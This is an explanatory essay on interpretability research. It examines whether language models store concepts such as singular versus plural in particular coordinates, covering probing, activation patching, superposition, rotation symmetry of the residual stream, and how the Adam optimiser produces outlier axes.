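# Whether a neural network stores a concept in particular coordinates

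## What it means to store a concept in particular coordinates

A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers, mostly by multiplying them by matrices learned in training. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers to assign a probability to every possible next token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate lists stand for. They often report that a network "represents" or "encodes" a concept, which leaves open where in the list the concept is stored. It may be stored only in certain entries, or it may be spread across many entries in a way that a different choice of axes would describe just as well.

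Grammatical number, the difference between singular and plural, is a convenient running example for this question. An English verb agrees with its subject, so "The key to the cabinet" takes "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are". *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls the subject the cue and the verb the target. The singular noun "cabinet" comes between them but doesn't affect the verb, so a model that gets "are" right has to retain the information that "keys" is plural until it reaches the verb.

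### Vectors, axes and directions

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token. It is a point in a space where each entry, or coordinate, gives the position along one axis. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the main vector for each token is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In Pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers, the residual stream has 2,048 coordinates. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP blocks work on one token at a time. They multiply the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector (8,192 entries in Pythia-1b), apply the same nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiply the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. A neuron is an entry that goes through this nonlinear function.

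A direction is an arrow of length one in this space, and it need not lie along any axis. Reading a vector along a direction means multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. If plural lies along (0.6, 0.8) in a toy space with two coordinates, the vector (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which is strongly plural, and the vector (4, −3) gives 0. The concept is well defined here, even though it is a weighted mix of both coordinates.

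A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, such as a plane within a larger space. A basis is a set of axes for a space or subspace. The same plane has infinitely many bases, just as one can map a floor by north and east or by the walls of the room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged when something in the architecture, such as the nonlinear function in an MLP, makes its axes different from other directions. If nothing in the architecture does this, one can change the axes and adjust the next weights to undo the change, and the model will still compute the same function.

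### Five claims about one concept

The word "encodes" can refer to several quite different findings. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. Language models did most of the annotation, and the count covers only how the claims were worded, not whether the findings are wrong. For grammatical number, the possible claims run from weak to strong as follows.

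1. A simple classifier can read singular or plural off the activations.
2. Changing a certain direction or subspace changes the verb.
3. Several later computations selectively reuse that same representation.
4. The representation lies along particular axes of this trained network.
5. Separately trained networks place it on corresponding axes.

Researchers usually read a concept off activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on stored activation vectors labeled "singular" or "plural". High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The vector at "keys" has to encode which word it is, and a probe could work out the grammatical number from that even if no later layer did. Many probes can also reach the same accuracy along different directions, as Joshi and colleagues point out, so their success does not reveal which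 direction the model uses, if any.

To find out whether the model uses the information, one has to change it and watch the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by replacing its activations with their average. Activation patching runs the model on two sentences and copies activations from one run into the other. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, turn both into scores. They start from the agreement gap G, the average logarithm of the probability of the base sentence's verb divided by the probability of the other verb. Then

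necessity = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

sufficiency = (G_base − G_patched) / (G_base − G_source)

where G_source is the gap on the sentence that supplies the copied activations. If the gap is 3 on the singular sentence and −3 on the plural one, a patch that brings it to 0 has a sufficiency of one half.

There is fairly good evidence that some direction or subspace controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reflected the hidden vectors of BERT, an older language model, to the opposite side of a low-dimensional subspace for grammatical number, which changed how the model conjugated verbs. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single axis for subject-verb agreement in each of six language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Removing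 the axis degraded agreement, and flipping it inverted the verb preference. Models may not represent singular and plural symmetrically, though. In the small model Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, turned plural verbs into singular ones by removing "plural" features, but the matching "singular" features worked less well. They take this as a sign that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of a mark.

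A direction can control the verb without being used for anything else. Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main channel for agreement in Pythia-1b. Suppose that such a channel affected only the choice of verb, and that the model kept a separate record for choosing between "it" and "they". Editing the channel would then change the verb but not the pronoun.

A representation is selectively reused when several specific later computations causally use it, and matched control representations do not have the same effect. For grammatical number, a transplant from "keys" into the sentence about "key" should change the verb, a later pronoun and a later choice between "this" and "these", but not the tense or topic. An edit of the same size in a random direction should not produce these changes. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports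 tests of this kind on tasks about relations, program states and proofs. Paths through the recovered representation accounted for 0.749 of the target effect, compared with 0.150 for matched control paths.

They nevertheless don't claim that the coordinates are unique, because different parameterizations can span subspaces with the same causal effect. An experiment in *Beyond Task Success* (2026) illustrates this. It kept a representation frozen and scored how well new tasks could use it after limited training. The score was 0.4096 in the original coordinates and 0.4099 after the same reversible change of coordinates was applied to every input, but it dropped when different inputs got different changes. Later computations may therefore need the coordinates to stay the same across inputs, even when the particular choice of coordinates makes no difference.

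Coordinate uniqueness is the claim that one set of axes carries the concept and no other set describes the network equally well. Testing this claim requires holding the subspace fixed, rotating the axes within it, and checking whether the alternatives do worse on a measure chosen beforehand. In Pythia-1b, 18 of roughly 131,000 MLP neurons carry most of agreement, which is suggestive, but that number needs to be compared with how many rotated axes would do the same job. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports a test of this type on axes learned by a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions. In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the learned axes gave a simpler account of the effects of removing several contributions than random rotations of the same subspace did. This suggests that the choice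 of axes can matter, but random rotations are only a sample of the alternatives, and learned axes are not the network's own neurons.

A concept that has its own neuron in one network may have no matching neuron in another. A second network, trained from a different random start, could spread grammatical number over forty neurons and choose verbs just as well. To support the claim that the axes of two networks correspond, a researcher would match them using some sentences, then check on other sentences that matched axes respond alike and that editing them has similar effects. The one-to-one match should also do about as well as a map that can mix axes freely.

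In Schiffman's smallest experiment, three tiny transformers learned the same four-state random process from different starting points. Each had a three-dimensional subspace, within 64 dimensions, that was both necessary and sufficient for the task. The subspaces were nearly at right angles to one another, yet their contents correlated at about 0.99 after a linear alignment. The experiment compared whole subspaces rather than individual axes, but networks that do not share a subspace can hardly share the axes in it by default.

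Location can also shift within a single training run. Yao and colleagues found that two attention heads controlled agreement early in Pythia-1b's training and a third head did so later, while accuracy stayed high. The important neurons changed less. Of the 21 most important at step 18,000, 18 were still among the most important at the end of training.

### Three meanings of "unique"

People who call a representation unique may mean that only one subspace stores the concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) offers a strict test. Let x and x′ be the activation vectors from two prompts, P the projection onto a subspace, and I the identity matrix. The subspace passes if replacing x with (I − P)x + Px′ always produces the result that x′ would have produced. The entire activation space passes trivially, because the replacement is then x′ itself, so the test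 must also require that no smaller subspace passes.

Even the smallest subspace that passes the test may not be the only one of its size. In the two-coordinate case, for example, a singular sentence might always give (0, 0) and a plural one (2, 0), while later layers read the component along (0.6, 0.8). The reading is then 0 for singular and 1.2 for plural. Copying only the first coordinate from the plural run into the singular run gives (2, 0), and copying only the component along (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.72, 0.96). Both vectors produce a reading of 1.2, so the line along which the data vary and the line along which later layers read both pass the test.

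"Unique" may instead refer to the axes within an agreed subspace. Let the columns of a matrix Q be perpendicular axes of length one for the subspace. The projection onto it is QQᵀ. Turning the axes by a rotation R replaces Q with QR, and the projection becomes QRRᵀQᵀ, which is still QQᵀ. An experiment that swaps only the whole subspace therefore gives the same result for every choice of axes. Joshi and colleagues conclude that individual axes have meaning only under an additional constraint, such as sparsity or statistical independence. When the subspace is a single line, as in Schiffman's agreement results, there is only one possible axis, apart from its sign, but it can still be out of line with every neuron's axis in the layer.

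A third meaning is that the network stores the concept only in those coordinates. The evidence often contradicts this. Hao found that when a sentence holds extra cues to the subject's number, such as an embedded verb that agrees with it, the middle layers also encode number at other token positions. Schiffman trained small transformers on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) for much longer than they needed, with a penalty on large weights. The subspace they used for the computation grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but the number that had to be removed to reduce the model to chance performance rose sharply.

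Whether a network stores a concept in only one place is independent of whether the concept has unique axes. A concept might lie on a single neuron in layer 5 and have a backup in layer 9, or it might be stored only once, in a plane with no unique choice of axes. Ma and colleagues list redundancy among the limits of their tests, because other paths can compensate when one is blocked.

### Neurons that respond to several things

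The question matters largely because most neurons, as far as anyone can tell, do not stand for a single concept. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum essay, notes that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation.

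The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks that had to compress many features into a few dimensions and then recover them. The networks represented only the few most important features when features were often active, but represented extra ones, with some interference, when features were rarely active. For example, five directions spaced evenly in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so activating one feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. A nonlinear function with a suitable threshold can discard a reading that small, and rare features are seldom active at the same time.

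Polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough dimensions for every feature. Suppose a network represents plural along (0.71, 0.71) and past tense along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each concept its own axis. Training may also produce the mixing by accident, when two features happen to land on the same neuron, as *Incidental polysemanticity* describes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* names two further possibilities, which are features that do not correspond to directions at all and dense codes, like the binary digits of a number, that have no meaningful features. However, it gives no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and its author thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of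 the polysemanticity people observe.

If features are perpendicular directions and there is no superposition, some rotation of the axes gives each feature its own coordinate. Superposition makes this impossible because there are more features than axes, so "the right coordinates" has to mean a list of more directions than the vector has entries.

### What turns on it in practice

How much we need to know about a concept's location depends on what we want to do with it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs the representation only up to an affine change of coordinates, that steering a model's behaviour requires the right subspace, and that editing a specific piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. Setting a polysemantic neuron to zero to change "plural" will also disturb whatever else that neuron responds to. Editing the correct subspace avoids some of that damage,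 but it removes the concept for good only if the concept is stored nowhere else, which few studies establish.

Monitoring depends less on the choice of coordinates. A probe that reads the whole vector can detect a concept in any basis, as long as the relation it learned holds on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that failed when the data changed. An alarm based on one supposed "plural neuron" is less reliable, because it also goes off for the neuron's other meanings and misses cases where the model represents the concept with a different mix of neurons.

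Loose talk of coordinates causes the most trouble when a finding is transferred to another model. Schiffman's agreement axis aligns across the six language models, so it is reasonable to look for a number axis in a seventh. But neuron 4,017 in one network has no special relation to neuron 4,017 in another, and anyone who wants to reuse a direction has to fit a map between the two models and test the edit again.

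## Why a transformer's internal axes can be rotated, and what fixes them

One can rotate a transformer's residual stream in any way without changing the model's predictions, provided that the weights around it are rotated to match. The neurons inside an MLP block allow almost no freedom of this kind.

### Rotating the residual stream

Let h be the residual vector for one token and R a rotation matrix of matching size, so that RᵀR = I. Some matrices write to h by adding a vector to it. These are the embedding table, which supplies the token's starting vector, and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. Other matrices read from h. These are the input matrices of the blocks and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Replacing every writing matrix W with RW and every reading matrix W with WRᵀ gives a rotated copy of the network.

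The copy computes the same function, as one can check by following a token through it.

1. The embedding writes Rh where the original wrote h.
2. The first block reads (WRᵀ)(Rh) = W(RᵀR)h = Wh. It receives exactly what it received before, so everything inside the block stays the same.
3. Where the original block added a vector z to the stream, the copy adds Rz, and the total becomes Rh + Rz = R(h + z).
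4. Every later block repeats steps 2 and 3, and the unembedding cancels the last R in the same way.

Each block adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the same rotation R has to apply throughout the network, from the embedding to the unembedding. If block 5 wrote in different axes from block 4, adding their outputs would combine coordinates that don't correspond.

The argument so far omits the rescaling that a transformer applies to the vector before each block reads the stream. Rotating and then rescaling must give the same result as rescaling and then rotating. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common methods, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. That number depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, so RMSNorm(Rh) = R·RMSNorm(h). In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which breaks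 this equality when the gains differ. Gains of (2, 1), for example, double the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged, so their effect depends on the choice of axes. But a reading matrix always comes next, so one can multiply the gains into its columns, set them all to one, and then rotate.

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this rotation symmetry for transformers with RMSNorm and used it to shrink trained models. They rotated the residual stream to align its axes with the directions in which the activations vary most, then deleted those with the least variation. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same symmetry to run language models with four-bit numbers.

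Without normalisation, any invertible matrix A could replace R, with A's inverse in the reading matrices, so one could stretch the axes as well as rotate them. Uneven stretching changes the lengths of vectors, so RMSNorm rules it out. That still leaves a lot of freedom, since a rotation of the 2,048 coordinates in Pythia-1b's stream has about 2.1 million independent angles.

The older method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the all-ones direction, so LayerNorm does not commute with every rotation. In two dimensions, the subtraction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). But if (1, 1) is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), the subtraction leaves (0.71, −0.71). The all-ones direction still does not favor any coordinate,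 because it makes the same angle with every coordinate axis. Ashkboos and colleagues removed the exception by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which leaves an equivalent network that uses RMSNorm and allows every rotation.

A small example shows what happens to a concept. Suppose that the first of two coordinates holds c, the strength of "plural", and the second holds an unrelated quantity u. A later layer reads the stream with (1, 0) and gets c. Now turn everything clockwise by 45 degrees:

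h = (c, u) becomes ((c + u)/√2, (u − c)/√2)

reader (1, 0) becomes (1/√2, −1/√2)

The new reading is (c + u)/2 − (u − c)/2, which equals c. For example, when c = 3 and u = 1, the stream holds (2.83, −1.41) and the reader still returns 3. The later layer receives the same number in both networks, even though only the original has a "plural coordinate".

### Why the neurons inside an MLP block are different

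ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces every negative entry with zero. With a ReLU between the stream and the reader in the example, h = (1, −1) becomes (1, 0) in the original axes, and the reader returns 1. In the rotated axes, h is (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), so the reader returns 0. A different reader would not help, because the vector (2, −2) also becomes (0, 0) after the rotation and the ReLU. Any reader would therefore return the same value for both vectors, whereas the original network returns 1 for (1, −1) and 2 for (2, −2).

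A real transformer always has a learned matrix between the residual stream and the nonlinearity. This matrix can absorb a rotation of the stream before the nonlinear function acts, so the stream's axes can be rotated freely. The neurons' axes can't, because no matrix separates them from the nonlinearity.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey and colleagues took a nonlinear function σ and looked for invertible matrices A such that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for some other matrix B and every x. Applying such an A before the nonlinearity and undoing B after it leaves the network's output unchanged. For ReLU, every such A reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains. For example, tripling a neuron's input weights and dividing its output weights by three changes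 nothing, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive c, though not for negative c.

*Relative Representations* (2024) gives the same general form, a reordering times a diagonal matrix, for the sigmoid function and for GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU used in GPT-2. But GELU does not allow free rescaling, because GELU(2) is about 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is about 1.68.

Attention heads fall in between. A head compares tokens by taking dot products of "query" and "key" vectors, so applying the same rotation to both leaves every comparison unchanged. Llama models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of these coordinates, which removes much of that freedom. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) covers all these cases in one proof, which allows one rotation of the residual stream, another for each attention block, and only a reordering of the MLP's neurons.

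| Part of the network | Changes of axes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, no normalisation | Any invertible matrix |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with gains folded in | Any rotation or reflection |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm with gains folded in | Rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones direction on its own line |
| Queries and keys, no rotary position encoding | Any rotation of both together |
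| MLP neurons, ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| MLP neurons, GELU | Reordering |

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this shortage of symmetries may justify studying ReLU networks neuron by neuron. It does at least make individual neurons well defined. The 18 neurons that Yao and colleagues found for verb agreement in Pythia-1b are specific parts of that network, whereas 18 coordinates of its residual stream would depend on the choice of axes. This doesn't mean that each neuron stands for one concept.

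### What the symmetry does and does not imply

The symmetry relates different settings of the weights that compute the same function. It does not show that the coordinates of the residual stream are meaningless in a particular trained network, where coordinate 7 may well respond to plurals and to nothing else. A rotated copy of that network would give the same output for every input but have no such coordinate, and this difference would be visible in the activations.

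Whether we should expect features to align with the axes depends on which of the equivalent settings training tends to produce. The initial weights usually come from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, so all rotated versions of a starting point are equally likely. If the training rule also treats all directions alike, rotating the starting point rotates the result in the same way. Every orientation of the finished network is then equally likely, and a typical feature is spread thinly over all the coordinates. Repeated alignment with the axes would therefore be evidence that something in training breaks the symmetry. It would not show that the coordinates are unique, because a rotated copy of the network still performs the same computation.

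### Interpretability without coordinates

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, takes the freedom to choose coordinates much further in the essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*. He describes a network as a chain of states, in which a function fᵢ maps each state xᵢ to the next. For any reversible transformation g, one can store g(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ if the function before it also applies g and the function after it first undoes g. The transformation can be nonlinear, such as a change to polar coordinates, which describe a vector by its length and a set of angles. Wentworth proposes that interpretability tools should assign the same meaning to the same internal structure whichever of these descriptions we use.

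Little of a network's structure is independent of the coordinate system. One exception is a bottleneck, such as a layer that turns 512 numbers into 512 others but uses only a 22-number summary of its input. Researchers can detect a bottleneck from the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input affect the output. Wentworth argues that close to any given point, no other structure is independent of coordinates, because suitable coordinates can turn the Jacobian into any other matrix of the same size and rank.

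Over larger regions, one can also compare which inputs give the same output. Suppose two functions each map the numbers 1 to 5 to two possible outputs. If one function sends three numbers to the first output and two to the second, and the other splits them four and one, no relabelling can turn one function into the other. For continuous functions, the corresponding comparison is topological, such as whether the inputs that give zero form a line or a circle.

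Wentworth guesses that a bit less than half of interpretability would come from low-dimensional summaries, and a small amount more from topology. He thinks sparsity is the main thing missing. If every coordinate system is allowed, some choice of coordinates will always make a layer look sparse, so finding sparsity is uninformative. He therefore wants to limit which transformations are allowed. He considers basing the limit on the data, the random starting weights or the training procedure, and thinks the most promising option is to keep only coordinate systems that survive small changes in the weights.

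One commenter objects that the architecture already supplies a preferred basis, because functions such as ReLU act on each coordinate separately. The reply was that ReLU singles out a basis only if changes of coordinates must be linear, and the essay also allows nonlinear ones. Another commenter notes that some structure from the data survives the network's mixing. For example, a convolutional layer mixes pixels within a small window of an image but not across distant windows, and a transformer keeps a link between its token positions and the words of the text.

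A later comment on the essay says that researchers have already shown ReLU networks to be identifiable up to reordering and rescaling their neurons, except for networks that could do the same job with fewer parameters. Random weights would produce such an exception with probability zero, but the commenter suspects that training pushes real networks close to one, since people can prune so many of their weights. If so, a large trained model may have more near-equivalent alternatives than reordering and rescaling its neurons would give.

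The disagreement is mostly about which changes of coordinates to allow. After a nonlinear change, the functions that map one state to the next are usually no longer transformer layers, so Wentworth is comparing a network with systems that nobody would train. His demand is a useful worst case, but a researcher who wants to explain a network in terms of its own weights can reasonably allow fewer changes.

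Another commenter suggests collecting the activation vectors for many inputs and finding the axes along which they vary most, next most, and so on. This works well within those limits. If the amount of variation differs for every axis, the axes are unique apart from sign, and they rotate with the network. A layer can therefore have a well-defined set of directions that are not its coordinate axes. But these directions are unique because of how we chose them, and nothing guarantees that "plural" lies along one of them.

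### Large values on a few axes

The coordinates of the residual stream do not look statistically similar, as they would if training treated all directions alike. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers certain coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model they trained at the AI company Anthropic. Its stream has 1,280 coordinates, so a feature in a random direction should put about 1/√1,280, or 3%, of its size into each one. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier and found that, in a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced outliers on a batch of 131,072 tokens.

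They chose kurtosis because it does not depend on a threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distances between a vector's entries and their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. Entries drawn from a bell curve give a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme entries raise it quickly. For example, one entry of 20 among 1,279 bell-curve entries of typical size 1 raises it to about 74.

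If no basis is special, each feature points in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions the entries of a random direction look like draws from a bell curve. An activation vector is a sum of such features, and sums of bell-curve draws also follow a bell curve, so the kurtosis should be about 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, but it fell almost exactly to 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations. They note that a kurtosis of 3 would not rule out a special basis, because a special basis could also have that kurtosis if the strengths of its features followed a bell curve.

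A single huge entry is enough to produce high kurtosis, even if the other 1,279 coordinates are an arbitrary mixture. The study therefore tests whether the axes are special in any way, which is a weaker condition than concepts lying along them.

LayerNorm was the first suspected cause, because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate gain to each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues trained a model that instead used RMSNorm with one gain shared by all coordinates, which works the same way in every rotated basis. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

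The second possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The researchers randomly rotated the weights of the trained RMSNorm model, as in the derivation above. The average loss rose by much less than the differences between models trained from different random starts, so the finished model did not need its original axes to limit rounding errors.

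It could still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations. One applied the same rotation wherever a layer read from the stream and its inverse wherever a layer wrote to it. The other used an unrelated rotation at every point where a layer read or wrote. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, and both had a stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

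The model with the shared rotation still had outliers, which reappeared when the researchers looked at the activations after the rotation, in the axes where the layers compute. In the model with unrelated rotations, these axes showed only slight traces of outliers, mostly in the early layers. Outliers therefore seem to require many layers that work in the same axes, each adding to the same few coordinates. The result is also evidence against precision as the cause, because the loss did not get worse when every layer had different axes.

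After excluding the other candidates, the researchers provisionally identified Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, as the strongest remaining candidate for the cause. An optimiser uses gradients, the slopes of the error with respect to each weight, to change the weights. Adam rescales the change for each weight separately, which gives a special role to the axes in which the computer stores the weights. The researchers did not train a model without Adam, and they allowed for a further cause that they had not identified.

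### How Adam singles out axes

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v, and changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε a small constant. On the first step m/√v is +1 or −1, so every weight moves by about the same amount.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Leaving out the minus sign and the learning rate, gradient descent first moves the weights by (3, 1), and Adam moves them by (1, 1). Now turn the axes counterclockwise by 45 degrees, so that the gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41). Gradient descent takes that step, which is still (3, 1) in the original axes. Adam takes the step (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes instead of (1, 1). *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains that Adam squares each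 entry of the gradient, and that this squaring does not commute with rotation. The only rotations or reflections that leave Adam's behaviour unchanged are those that reorder the axes or flip their signs.

Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus ran the comparison missing from the Anthropic study in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which reuses part of earlier steps but still treats all directions alike. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, even though gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive. The comparison is clean for one small model, but the two methods differ in speed and in much else besides their treatment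 of axes.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the axes. In GPT-2 models, the kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent. RMSProp is simpler than Adam but also rescales each weight separately. Removing biases or using a single gain for all coordinates did not remove the outliers. The researchers then built OrthoAdam, which works like Adam but keeps its running averages in rotated coordinates. Together with a change to the attention formula, it reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without harming performance. OrthoAdam still adapts its steps, so adaptivity alone cannot produce the outliers, and it matters that Adam adapts in the same axes in which the model stores its weights.

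*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) supports the same conclusion, reporting smaller outliers with lower learning rates and with a larger ε. When ε is much larger than √v, the step is nearly proportional to the averaged gradient, so Adam loses most of its preference for particular axes. The paper also compares Adam with gradient descent on an image task, where gradient descent again produced fewer outliers. Both learn at similar speed on that task, which removes one weakness of the children's-story experiment.

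Rotations did no harm in the Anthropic study, but *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters learned significantly worse when Adam had to work in rotated coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) finds the same across several tasks. The rotations in these two papers mix weights that do quite different jobs, in some cases across the entire network. The second paper found less damage when each rotation stayed within a single layer. The Anthropic rotations turned only the residual stream and left every weight matrix with its own axes. Adam may therefore benefit from the separation between individual weights without needing any particular axes in the residual stream.

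The choice of axes can also change which function a network learns. Singh trained transformers that started as the same function but with the queries and keys inside each attention head rotated differently. Under gradient descent, the copies kept computing the same function, apart from small drift caused by rounding-sized differences. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. Singh also compared nine optimisers on a simpler problem, recovering a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. At their best settings, all four whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes recovered the matrix more accurately than all five that work coordinate by coordinate. At most of the larger problem sizes, though, one of the four did worse than Adam.

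The outliers may become less common as optimisers change. With Muon, a newer method that updates each weight matrix as a whole, rotating the coordinates rotates the updates in the same way. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that Muon and several related methods amount to Adam-like steps in rotated coordinates, with the rotation computed from the gradient. It adds that developers who use such methods often still train the embedding and output matrices with Adam. Those two matrices write to and read from the residual stream, so a preference for its original axes could persist. Direct evidence on Muon is thin. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, but the differences were small, and kurtosis was slightly higher on another.

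None of this shows that concepts line up with the axes. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are large whatever the input, and suspect that they don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input. A coordinate that is always large can't distinguish a singular subject from a plural one by its size alone. *S2D* (2026) takes the more moderate view that the main directions in the weights carry meaningful content, but their extreme size is mostly a product of the optimiser. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features learned by sparse autoencoders align with the outlier coordinates, but leave testing this to future work.

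### Activation functions with axes of their own

The algebra for ReLU explains why neurons could be special, but not whether they become special during training. An ordinary activation function acts on each coordinate, so its axes and the neurons are the same, and any alignment could be due to either. To separate the two, Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, designed functions that act along directions other than the coordinate axes. In one network with 24 neurons, a tanh function acted along 48 such directions.

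The networks were autoencoders, trained to compress and then rebuild either images of handwritten digits or small colour photographs. Bird removed other likely sources of preferred axes by using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, drawing the initial weights from a bell curve, and omitting normalisation. Bird also left out the activation function just before the layer under study, so it could not force the values there into a particular shape.

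The test for alignment sweeps a narrow cone around the plane containing two of the function's directions and measures the share of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. In the main example, the cone extends about 26 degrees from its centre. If the activations cluster around the function's directions, this share rises and falls as the cone passes each one. Only trained networks showed this pattern. When the function's directions differed from the coordinate axes, the activations clustered around the function's directions rather than the axes.

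This is good evidence that a nonlinear function can draw activations toward its own axes without Adam. It does not conflict with the low kurtosis in transformers trained by gradient descent, because those measurements concern the residual stream, where a learned matrix always comes before the nonlinearity. But the networks were small, and activations clustered around only some of the available directions. Bird also cautions that clustering across a whole dataset suggests, but does not establish, that individual directions stand for concepts. Some further tests used subsets of images that people would recognise as a category, and in these some neurons were specific to a single category.

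Specialised coordinates can also appear where no activation function acts directly. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used the activations of image models to predict one person's brain scans. They compared predictions from only the most useful coordinates with predictions from equally small sets taken from randomly rotated activations. In some vision transformers, a few original coordinates predicted the scans much better than the rotated ones, even though the layer outputs had no nonlinearity. The effect was stronger in models trained on images with captions or on images alone than in models of the same architecture trained to name the objects in pictures.

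Since the architecture stayed the same, something about training must account for the difference. Robinson and Bonner mention optimisers such as Adam as a leading explanation, but they do not test it in their conference abstract. One person's brain responses are also a limited measure of what a coordinate is for.

### What a fixed vocabulary pins down

The output tokens give some directions a definite role, whatever axes we use. In the sentence about the keys, the model must give "are" a higher score than "is". The difference between the scores is (w₁ − w₂) · h, where w₁ and w₂ are the unembedding's rows for "are" and "is" and h is the final vector after normalisation. The score for "are" is therefore higher only if h has a positive component along w₁ − w₂. Rotating the network turns h and both rows together, so the angle between h and w₁ − w₂ is the same in every rotated copy. We can likewise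 measure the angle between a concept's direction and w₁ − w₂ without referring to particular coordinates.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) used angles of this kind to compare what each block in small 12-layer language models adds to the stream with the direction of the model's final answer. The attention blocks' outputs were 75 to 96 degrees from that direction at every depth. The MLP blocks' outputs were about 85 degrees from it through most of the network, but the angle fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers.

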